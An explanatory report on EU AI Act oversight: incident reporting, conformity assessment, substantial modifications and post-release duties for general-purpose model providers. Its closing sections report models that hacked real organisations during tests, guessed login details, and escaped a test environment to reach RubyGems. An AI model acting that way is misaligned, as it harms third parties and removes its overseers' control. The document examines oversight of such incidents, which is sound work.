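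Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider might still be tempted to stay silent, since a report can lead to a recall within a week. The main safeguard is that deployers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, who should therefore learn of a death the provider hides unless the deployer hides it too.

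### Harm that never looks like an incident

That safeguard works only if somebody notices the harm. A biased ranking can affect thousands of people without anyone reporting it, since neither a rejected applicant nor an average employer sees enough cases to notice the bias. Sidhu and colleagues warn that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some diffuse effects, which leaves detection to the people affected. They cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Automated monitoring can therefore miss many problems, but people are less likely to catch them in hiring, because a cloud customer can often tell that something is wrong, while a rejected applicant cannot see how the tool scored everyone else.

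Sidhu and colleagues also list among the field's open problems how to count harm spread across many people and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In the railway station example, the face recognition system wrongly flagged about 300 passengers a day. The definition in Article 3(49) does not settle whether that counts as 300 incidents, one, or none until the police detain somebody unlawfully.

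Even a provider with complete figures must decide whether the bias is unlawful before it knows whether it has an incident. Under EU equality law, a neutral criterion that puts women at a disadvantage can be lawful if it has an objective justification, so a low shortlisting rate for women is evidence of a possible infringement, but not proof. Article 73 accepts a "reasonable likelihood" that the system caused the incident, but has no similar wording about whether an infringement took place. A cautious provider would send an incomplete report once unlawful discrimination looked likely, but others could keep investigating for months. If the tool's customers are spread across several member states, the bias might also be a widespread infringement, which would have a two-day reporting deadline even though the harm can take a year to recognise.

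Article 73 also sets no limit on how long a provider may take to discover an incident. In the hiring example, a monthly check revealed the problem after about 90 women had missed the shortlist. With a yearly check, the number could have reached 1,080, and a report 15 days after discovery would still have been on time. Sidhu and colleagues propose that organisations set targets for mean time to detection, the average time between the start of an incident and its discovery, and take a further step, such as an external audit, if they miss a target. They accept that harms without a clear start will take longer to detect.

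Near misses are also outside the definition, which covers only harm that has occurred. If a dispatcher notices that the system has ranked a heart attack as non-urgent and sends an ambulance in time, the provider does not have to report the error. Established high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, because they reveal dangerous conditions before anyone gets hurt. Extending Article 73 to near misses would create a lot of work for authorities, which must respond to every report within seven days. A separate channel without that deadline would be more practical.

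The best reply to these criticisms is that incident reports are only one part of oversight. Routine monitoring under Article 72 should detect such patterns, and the provider's duties under Article 20 to correct the system and warn the authority do not depend on the definition of a serious incident. Authorities can also investigate without an incident report if they have sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk. Sidhu and colleagues similarly regard public incident databases as an addition to monitoring by providers and deployers rather than a replacement for it.

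The reply is convincing for a provider that compares shortlisting rates every month, but much weaker for one that never does, because Article 72 does not prescribe any metrics and authorities do not routinely receive monitoring results. Authorities therefore find it hard to tell whether a provider looked for bias and found none or never looked.

Equality bodies could help close this gap. Under Article 77, they can request documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to establish whether an infringement has occurred, they can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. For the CV-screening tool, testers could submit pairs of applications that differed only in whether they contained an employment gap. These tests would reveal the fault without data from the 200 employers, but an equality body would first need a reason to suspect this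 tool.

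## When does the EU AI Act require an outside check, and when must it be repeated?

Before any high-risk system goes on sale, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit and education, the provider assesses its own system. Outside bodies assess many regulated products, and they assess biometric systems unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards.

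These rules are in Article 43. The Omnibus did not postpone that article, but like the monitoring duty, it has no practical effect until the high-risk rules start.

### Internal control or a notified body

The Act calls the provider's own assessment "internal control". Nobody outside the company has to read the technical documentation before the system goes on sale. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written policies and procedures for designing, testing and maintaining AI systems, complies with Article 17. It checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements and verifies that its development process and its monitoring after release match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the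 CE mark.

The alternative is an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for this work. The body examines the same quality management system and documentation and decides whether to issue a certificate. The CE mark is the same either way, except that the notified body's identification number follows it if one took part.

Most providers of Annex III systems must use internal control. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this applies to systems in points 2 to 8 of the annex, and the procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". These points cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. They also cover systems that rank emergency calls, which therefore need no outside check even though a mistake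 could kill someone. A provider can still hire an auditor, but the auditor's opinion has no special status under Article 43.

Point 1 of Annex III covers biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features, or infer their emotions. It does not cover unlocking a phone with a face, because the phone only verifies that the person is its owner. Providers of the listed systems may use internal control if they have applied harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law) or common specifications (which the Commission can adopt itself). A notified body must do the assessment if neither exists, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

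Whether a biometric system needs an outside check therefore depends heavily on when the delayed standards arrive. If there are still no standards or specifications in December 2027, a notified body will have to assess every new biometric system in point 1. Once a complete set of standards or specifications exists, a provider that follows all of it can assess its own system, even one it sells to the police.

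When an outside check is required, the provider can normally choose any notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead. This removes the commercial relationship between assessor and provider. But the same authority may later have to investigate a face recognition system it approved, and might be slow to conclude that the approval was a mistake.

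### Machinery and medical devices

Annex I divides product laws into two groups. Makers of products in Section A follow their sector's assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 43 does not apply to an industrial robot. The Commission must add equivalents of certain provisions to machinery law, but Article 43 is not one of them. The assessment procedures in machinery law will therefore determine whether an outsider checks the AI in a robot.

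Medical devices remain in Section A, which is a little surprising. Wery (2026) notes in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* that duplication with existing rules was a particularly visible problem for device makers. But the AI Act rarely creates a new outside check on a device, because a device is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if its own sector's law already requires third-party assessment. The AI Act then adds questions about data, logging and human oversight to that assessment.

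Some product laws let a maker that follows harmonised standards skip assessment by an outside body (a notified body). Makers of products that contain high-risk AI can use this option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI requirements. A product can therefore count as high-risk because the law requires an outside assessment, even though its maker can lawfully avoid that assessment.

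The Omnibus made the rules for regulated products stricter in one respect. The original Article 43(3) applied only a few parts of the notified-body procedure to them, mostly those on access to data and testing. The amended version adds an assessment of the quality management system, followed by periodic audits. The European Union describes this change in a recital as a technical correction. Companies may include the AI elements in the quality system they already run under their sector's law.

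Bodies that already assess products under these laws may also assess the AI requirements if the authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A recital describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would mean it ends about six months before the high-risk rules for products begin in August 2028. However, the article itself sets only a deadline for applying, so a body that applies on time can arguably keep working while it waits for a decision.

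### What a notified body does

In the assessment described on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body decides whether the provider's quality management system meets Article 17 and examines the technical documentation for each system the provider wants to sell. The provider must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

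The notified body can obtain the training, validation and testing data it needs for its work, including through remote access. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out its own. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and given reasons for its request.

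With these powers, an assessor could find the tripled error rate in the railway station by running the system on dark winter footage. But the assessor is required to test the system only if they find the provider's own tests unsatisfactory. An assessor who accepts a report based on well-lit images, and does not think to ask about winter, could certify the system without running it.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails, the body must explain its refusal in detail, and a provider whose training data caused the failure must retrain the system before applying again. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five years for Annex I products. The notified body can extend it by up to the same length each time, but only after another assessment. Providers can appeal the notified body's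 decisions.

The notified body must also audit the provider periodically. It can visit the places where the provider designs and tests its systems, and retest certified systems. Annex VII does not specify an audit frequency, so yearly audits or a single audit halfway through a four-year certificate could both satisfy its wording.

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses and of other operators, such as a deployer with a financial interest in the system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The body must also have documented procedures to protect its impartiality, keep what it learns confidential and carry liability insurance, according to the European Commission's *Article 31* page. The body and its assessors may not help to design or market high-risk systems, and the article specifically mentions consultancy as a conflict of interest.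 These rules do not prevent the provider from choosing the body and paying its fees.

The Omnibus changes who chooses the notified body for a small group of systems. If the AI Office supervises a system that needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment and assigns it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the assignment immediately if the body does poor work. A biometric system built by the developer of its underlying general-purpose model could fall into this group.

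A notified body may assess only the types of system it is designated for. The Omnibus added a list of codes for these types. To assess face recognition, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. Generative AI has its own code, and AI agents come under one for "emerging" technologies.

### Three systems compared

The table applies these rules to new versions of three systems that go on sale after the high-risk rules begin.

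| | CV-screening tool | Face recognition for police searches of recorded footage | Diagnostic software that reads medical scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Annex III, point 4 | Annex III, point 1 | Medical device that needs third-party assessment under device law |
| Who assesses it | The provider | The market surveillance authority, unless the provider has fully applied the standards and chooses internal control | A notified body, as part of the device assessment |
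| Longest certificate | None | Four years | Five years |
| Outside audits after release | None under Article 43 | Periodic, if the authority did the assessment | Periodic |
| Who first judges whether a change needs a new assessment | The provider | The authority, if it did the assessment | The maker, subject to device law's own rules on changes |

If a shopping centre bought the same face recognition software, only one answer would change, because the provider could then pick its own notified body. The diagnostic software is assumed to belong to a class of device for which the law always requires a notified body. If device law allowed its maker to self-certify from the start, the software would not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

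### When a change calls for a new assessment

A system must go through conformity assessment again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The requirement applies whether the provider keeps selling the system or a single customer goes on using it.

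The word "affects" in the definition is open to interpretation, but it probably means that the old evidence of compliance no longer covers the new version. It is unlikely to mean that the system has stopped complying, because the provider would then have to repair or withdraw it anyway. Recital 128 supports this reading, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and a provider could point out that the definition does not contain the word "may".

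The notified body that issued a certificate decides whether a change needs a full new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The provider must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and about any such changes the provider discovers later. Under internal control, as with the CV-screening tool, the provider alone decides whether a change is substantial and, if it is, carries out the new assessment.

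If a hospital makes a substantial modification to a triage tool it bought, it becomes the tool's provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. The Omnibus specifies the help the original provider must then give, including documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider does not have to give this help if it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. This exception is meant for tools that were not high-risk to begin with.

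Drift, by contrast, does not trigger a new assessment, because the definition of a substantial modification requires a change to the AI system. When winter light triples the error rate in the railway station, nobody has modified the system. The provider must still notice and correct the problem, but the certificate stays valid in the meantime. If the provider then retrains the system on winter footage, the retraining may count as a substantial modification and so require a new assessment. This gives providers some reason to put up with a system that is slowly getting worse.

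### Changes fixed in advance

Some systems continue to learn after release, and many others need regular retraining. If every new version required an assessment, a provider that retrained its face recognition system once a month could need 48 assessments during a four-year certificate. Article 43(4) avoids this for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system "and its performance" do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

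The exemption probably applies more broadly than its wording suggests, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment, whether or not the system learns by itself. A provider that retrains its model by hand every month should be able to rely on this exclusion.

A useful plan has to be fairly specific, because a statement such as "We will improve the model from time to time" determines nothing in advance. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a comparable US Food and Drug Administration arrangement for medical software. Manufacturers specify which changes they expect to make and, separately, how they will carry out and check each one so that the device stays safe and effective. An AI Act plan could likewise list the permitted changes, the tests that each new version must pass,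 and the range within which its performance must stay.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) considers it untenable in practice to anticipate every permissible change in such a plan, especially for generative AI, where the intended use is often vague. This seems right for open-ended assistants, but the problem is smaller for a CV-screening tool, which has a narrow purpose and results the provider can count.

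### Is the updated system still the same system?

Ferrario argues more broadly that the Act relies on judgements about whether a changed system is still the same system, without offering a full test for them. In one of the paper's cases, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints to protect older people and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it is a different system that needs a full reassessment.

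Under the test Ferrario proposes, a system remains the same over time if its function, the requirements for working properly, and the level at which it meets them all stay constant. The level is a grade, such as high, medium or low, based on measurements of qualities such as accuracy, safety and fairness. Small movements within a grade do not matter, but a drop to a lower one should prompt a reassessment. In the hospital, the fairness constraints and new explanations change the requirements, so the system is no longer the same one unless the provider had planned these changes.

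Unlike the Act, this test would count the railway station's system as new if the tripled error rate lowered its grade, even though nobody had changed the software. That removes the advantage of leaving a degraded system alone. Taken literally, though, the test could classify the system as a new one every November and as the old one again every March. The system performs poorly in winter because the footage is darker, which calls for a repair rather than a new certificate.

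Combining several measurements into one grade is also a problem because the Act requires a system to meet each requirement separately. Ferrario suggests that a temporary decline in one dimension could be tolerable if the others remain high, but the Act does not allow that trade. A provider could design the grades so that a serious failure on any one measure lowers the grade, but it would then learn little that it could not see from the separate measurements.

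The paper's criticism that the Act has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same is more persuasive. Companies often sell one product under several names, and a regulator that finds a fault in one version needs to know which others to investigate. The Omnibus has since made this gap more important by extending the exemption for older systems to later copies of the same "type and model", a phrase it does not define. A company that gives a 2027 CV-screening tool a new name and interface in 2029 will have a strong financial interest in calling it the same model.

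### Updates that users cannot see

A change well short of a substantial modification can still matter to the people who use the system. Ferrario and Hatherley study what they call update opacity, which occurs when even expert users cannot tell why a new version of a model gives a different answer from the old one for the same input.

The paper's main example is a system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site or transfer the patient to a specialist centre. After eight months of use, new scanner software alters the images slightly. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves a little, and the system stays within the limits set in its conformity assessment. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendation switches more often in borderline cases.

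Four days later in this hypothetical case, a doctor who doesn't know about the update follows the system's advice, and a patient who should have been transferred deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system had changed. Every step would be lawful under Article 43.

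Telling users about every update would bury the important ones, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. Let m(t₀) be the list of performance measurements at release and m(tᵢ) the same list after update i. The provider calculates the distance Δ between the two lists and informs users if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where ε is a limit chosen for that system. The simplest distance adds up the absolute changes. For the CV-screening tool, suppose the list has three entries:

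| Measurement | At release | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of shortlisted applicants whom recruiters judge suitable | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Over-55s' shortlisting rate divided by that of younger applicants | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.07 |

The distance is 0.16. With a limit of 0.10, the provider would have to tell employers about the update, even though both ratios are still above 0.8, the threshold for an investigation under its monitoring plan. Each update is always compared with the original release, so a provider cannot avoid telling customers about a large change by splitting it into small ones.

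The rule depends on which measures the provider lists. If the provider measured only the suitability of shortlisted applicants, the distance would be 0.02 and no one would be told about the update. Similarly, the stroke system's overall performance improved, so a warning would appear only if the provider tracked recommendations for elderly patients separately.

### A retrained model, a new threshold and a new language model

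The provider of the CV-screening tool retrains its scoring model every month on recent applications. The technical documentation lists the data sources and states that a new version may be released only if no more than 40 of the 2,000 test CVs change result and women's shortlisting rate stays above 80% of men's in every job category. A version that meets these conditions is a planned change and needs no new assessment. Without such a plan, the provider would have to check each month whether the new data had affected compliance. In their overview of change types, Ferrario and Hatherley treat new data sources and shifts in performance between groups as possible reasons for a new assessment.

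Changing a threshold takes seconds but can alter a system more than long retraining does. Face recognition software reports a match when the similarity between two faces exceeds a set score. If the police lower that score to catch more wanted people, the system might wrongly flag 300 passengers a day instead of 100. The change counts as planned if the original assessment covered a range of scores that includes the new one, with the error rates for each. If the assessment covered only the original score, the change is very likely substantial, because the system no longer has the accuracy that the assessor accepted. A police force that made a substantial change on its own initiative could become the system's provider.

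Replacing the underlying language model is the clearest case for a new assessment. The new model may extract different facts from a CV, weigh them differently and fail on different cases, so hardly any of the old test results still apply. Recital 128 suggests that a new operating system can affect compliance, so a new language model certainly can.

Minor updates from the same supplier are harder to classify. In the hiring example, the March update passed the provider's test but penalised gaps in employment. It was probably a substantial modification, because the provider had not determined in advance how it would perform, and a ratio of 0.7 for warehouse jobs was outside what the provider had planned to accept. The provider could not have known this until the April figures arrived. It could argue that it had planned for model updates, since its monitoring plan included a test for them, but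 that argument is weak because the plan did not establish how this update would perform.

The definition is awkward because it depends on an effect that may become visible only after release. Restoring the earlier model solves the immediate problem, because the provider had already assessed that version. A redesigned model that handles employment gaps properly would need a new conformity assessment. For a hiring tool, the provider would repeat its own internal control, which might take a few weeks and involves no outsider.

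### The case for and against self-assessment

Lawmakers deliberately limited outside assessment. Recital 125 gives the reason: professional certifiers have experience in product safety, but AI systems not related to products pose different kinds of risk. Self-assessment is therefore the general rule for those systems, at least in an initial phase. Very few notified bodies assess AI, so requiring outside assessment for every system could also keep harmless products off the market while their makers waited. The cost would be hardest on small companies. They may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, but they would still have to pay for the assessment.

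Market surveillance authorities can still check self-assessed systems. They can demand the documentation, investigate and impose fines. A certificate issued before the CV-screening tool went on sale in January would not have prevented the harm in April, because the March update introduced the fault.

However, self-assessment lets the provider answer every doubtful question in its own favour. The provider interprets general words such as "appropriate", chooses the tests and decides which changes are substantial. It may even decide that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk, if it documents why the system poses no significant risk and registers it. Ferrario warns that vague rules may encourage companies to exploit the ambiguity and avoid reassessment. Providers have the most reason to do so when a notified body is involved, because a new assessment then takes time and money. But in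 those cases the notified body decides whether a new assessment is needed, as long as the provider tells it about the change.

Supervision after release also protects people less well in hiring, credit and education than it does with physical products, because a biased ranking rarely attracts attention the way a faulty lift does. Yet the Act requires outside checks mainly for products that already needed them under product law, and largely omits them for hiring, credit and education, where people are least able to detect a fault themselves.

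On balance, self-assessment is much easier to justify before release than after it. An outside examination of every hiring tool before launch would be expensive and would miss any later changes. Regular outside audits with tests would have had a reasonable chance of finding the penalty for employment gaps. The Commission could introduce these audits without new legislation by Parliament and the Council, because Article 43(6) allows it to extend the notified-body procedure, "or parts thereof", to the other uses in Annex III. It would have to adapt the rules slightly, since Annex VII allows tests during an audit only for systems that already have a certificate.

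Before using this power, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity is easy to count, but evidence about internal control will come largely from monitoring data and incident reports that the providers themselves produce. A provider that assesses its system carelessly is unlikely to monitor it well, so to find out whether self-assessment works, authorities would have to test a random sample of self-assessed systems.

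## What does the EU require of general-purpose AI models after release?

In the hiring example, the fault came from an update to a supplier's language model. The AI Act has separate rules for suppliers like this one. Unlike the high-risk rules, these already apply. They took effect on 2 August 2025, but models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

### Why models have rules of their own

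Whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model may run inside a CV-screening tool, a tutoring app and a bank's customer service, and a dangerous flaw in it may affect all three. The companies selling those products usually cannot examine the model. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says that developers therefore have a "particular responsibility" to help regulators and downstream companies understand their models.

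*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further), integrators and deployers. In the hiring example, the supplier is the model provider and the company selling the tool is an integrator.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation duties, with some exceptions for open-source models. The duties closest to monitoring apply only to models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to qualify, but its provider can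 argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

The words "specific to" exclude many ordinary faults. A much simpler model could also penalise gaps in employment, so the bias in the hiring example is probably not a systemic risk, even if the supplier's model is among the most advanced. The company that sells the tool would itself still have to find the bias.

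### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four main duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

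The article sets no intervals or deadlines in days. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a more detailed way to meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and it treats four risks as systemic in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

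Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page says that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that the Act gives companies for following harmonised standards or common specifications adopted by the Commission. The Code says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could still find a company in breach of Article 55 even if it follows every measure.

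The Commission's page lists 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, fewer than the 26 early signatories Kroet (2025) reported. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, and DeepSeek is not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show another way that they meet them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter can't rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the duties that chapter covers.

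### Monitoring a model in use

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires "appropriate post-market monitoring" from the day a model goes on the market until the provider retires it. The monitoring is mainly meant to show whether the model's systemic risks are still acceptable. Providers must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has.

The Code suggests eleven methods, which providers must consider but need not use. Several rely on people outside the company, through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding flaws. A provider can also search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse, or analyse inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. It can also monitor a model's hidden chain of thought, the text the model generates while working towards an answer. For a closed model, outsiders usually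 cannot see this text unless the provider gives them access.

A company that builds products on its own model must monitor the model in those products. The Code has no equivalent rule for products that other companies build. If the supplier in the hiring example also runs a chatbot, it must monitor the model there, but it may see little of what happens in the CV-screening tool. Providers of downloadable models see even less, because customers run the models on their own computers. Customers can also keep their copies after a recall.

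The provider also decides which risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it sets measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities and explains why they are adequate. If a risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to act, such as by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. As with Article 72, a provider can monitor diligently against a threshold that is too lenient. But here the AI Office receives the justification in a Model Report, which the provider must normally submit by the time the model goes on the market.

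Measure 7.6 requires providers to update this report when something, such as a serious incident or a new capability, materially undermines the case for accepting the risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to a model on the market, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Providers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due for release in less than a month, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

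### When outsiders examine the model

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified independent evaluators to take part in the full risk assessment, which a provider carries out before release and again after release when Measure 7.6 requires a new one. The provider need not repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, experience of evaluating models and good information security. They must also have enough time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

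Measure 3.5 requires providers to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. Evaluators should be able to test the most capable version on the market, read any chain of thought it has, and test the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They need the last version because a refusal doesn't show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or a safeguard is blocking it. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

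A company doesn't need outside evaluators before release in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, a developer might release a large model after a full assessment, then a smaller one. The smaller model qualifies if it scores no higher than the large one on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk), creates no materially different risk scenario and has no known feature that would make it materially more dangerous. This exemption also removes the duty to give evaluators access after release.

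Comparing a model with a reference model is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests, but the provider makes the comparison itself. A model that was on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as the reference without a full assessment, if there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This option is of little use for today's most capable models, which easily outperform anything from early 2025, but it could cover many smaller ones.

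The other situation is when the company looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must also explain in its Model Report why it has no evaluators. A shortage of evaluators therefore does not have to delay a release, but it leaves the AI Office with fewer independent results to compare with the company's own.

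To count as independent, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. A single fee presumably does not create dependence, but the Code doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income may come from one provider.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for the first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

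| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

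If a developer learns on 1 June that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network, its first report is due by 6 June. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If that happens on 20 July, a final report analysing the causes is due by 18 September.

Most of these deadlines match those in Article 73, but the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart there. Its legal basis is a little uncertain because the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company could argue that a breach that damaged nothing and infringed nobody's rights is not a serious incident. A signatory would find this argument hard to defend because it would make the five-day deadline almost pointless, but a company that never signed the Code could rely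 on it more easily.

The Code does not require a separate report for near misses either. But a provider may have to update its Model Report after a near miss, and when it reports a serious incident, it must include any pattern of near misses that could reasonably be connected to that incident.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns the people who manage systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment, focusing on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. That measure requires companies to allocate four responsibilities. The table shows an arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient for larger companies.

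| Responsibility | Who might hold it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk or audit committee of the board | Supervise how the company manages risk |
| Ownership | Head of research or head of product | Manage the model's risks and respond to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Help the risk owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit | Tell the board whether these arrangements are adequate |

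Under this arrangement, the chief risk officer must not also be responsible for research or products. A head of product who wants to release a model on time has a reason to underestimate its risks, so somebody without that deadline should check the risk assessment. "Monitoring" here means watching how the company handles risk, not measuring the model.

Suppose people post on a public forum, after a model's release, how to get around its safeguards against cyberattacks. The head of product, who is responsible for the risk, must decide whether to restrict the model. The chief risk officer reassesses the danger and can challenge that decision. Internal auditors later check whether the right people learned of the posts promptly and whether the company followed its own procedures.

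All of these people work for the developer or sit on its board. Internal auditors may see emails and minutes that outsiders would not, and they can be candid with the board because their reports are confidential. But the public cannot rely much on their assurance, and they may never run the model. An outside evaluator could try the method from the forum and publish the result. Measure 8.1 also mentions outside assurance "as appropriate", such as from third-party auditors, but that assurance also concerns the company's processes.

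### What the AI Office can demand

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage with model providers informally before 2 August 2026. Since then it has had enforcement powers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission may also interview company staff during investigations (Fortune, 2026).

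The AI Office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a provider's practices and asks for improvements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that other EU bodies, including the Agency for Fundamental Rights, have called for strong enforcement.

The AI Office has used its power to request information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests and describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The questions covered security, independent external testing and post-market monitoring,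 according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a recall by early December.

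### Incidents before release

The incidents behind these questions happened during testing, and most of what is publicly known about them comes from the developers. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test. These disclosures show that developers investigate their own tests and sometimes publish embarrassing results.

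They don't show how many incidents remain unpublished. Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission said the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori is less certain, because the Act is product legislation centred on placing products on the market, and a model in testing may not be on the market yet.

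The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since hacking harms its victims whether or not the model was for sale. It is also easier to defend when the model being tested is a new version of one already on sale, because the Code treats different versions as the same model. Gori's doubt is stronger for an entirely new model. The Code's commitment to report incidents covers the whole lifecycle, but a voluntary code cannot extend the AI Office's legal powers.

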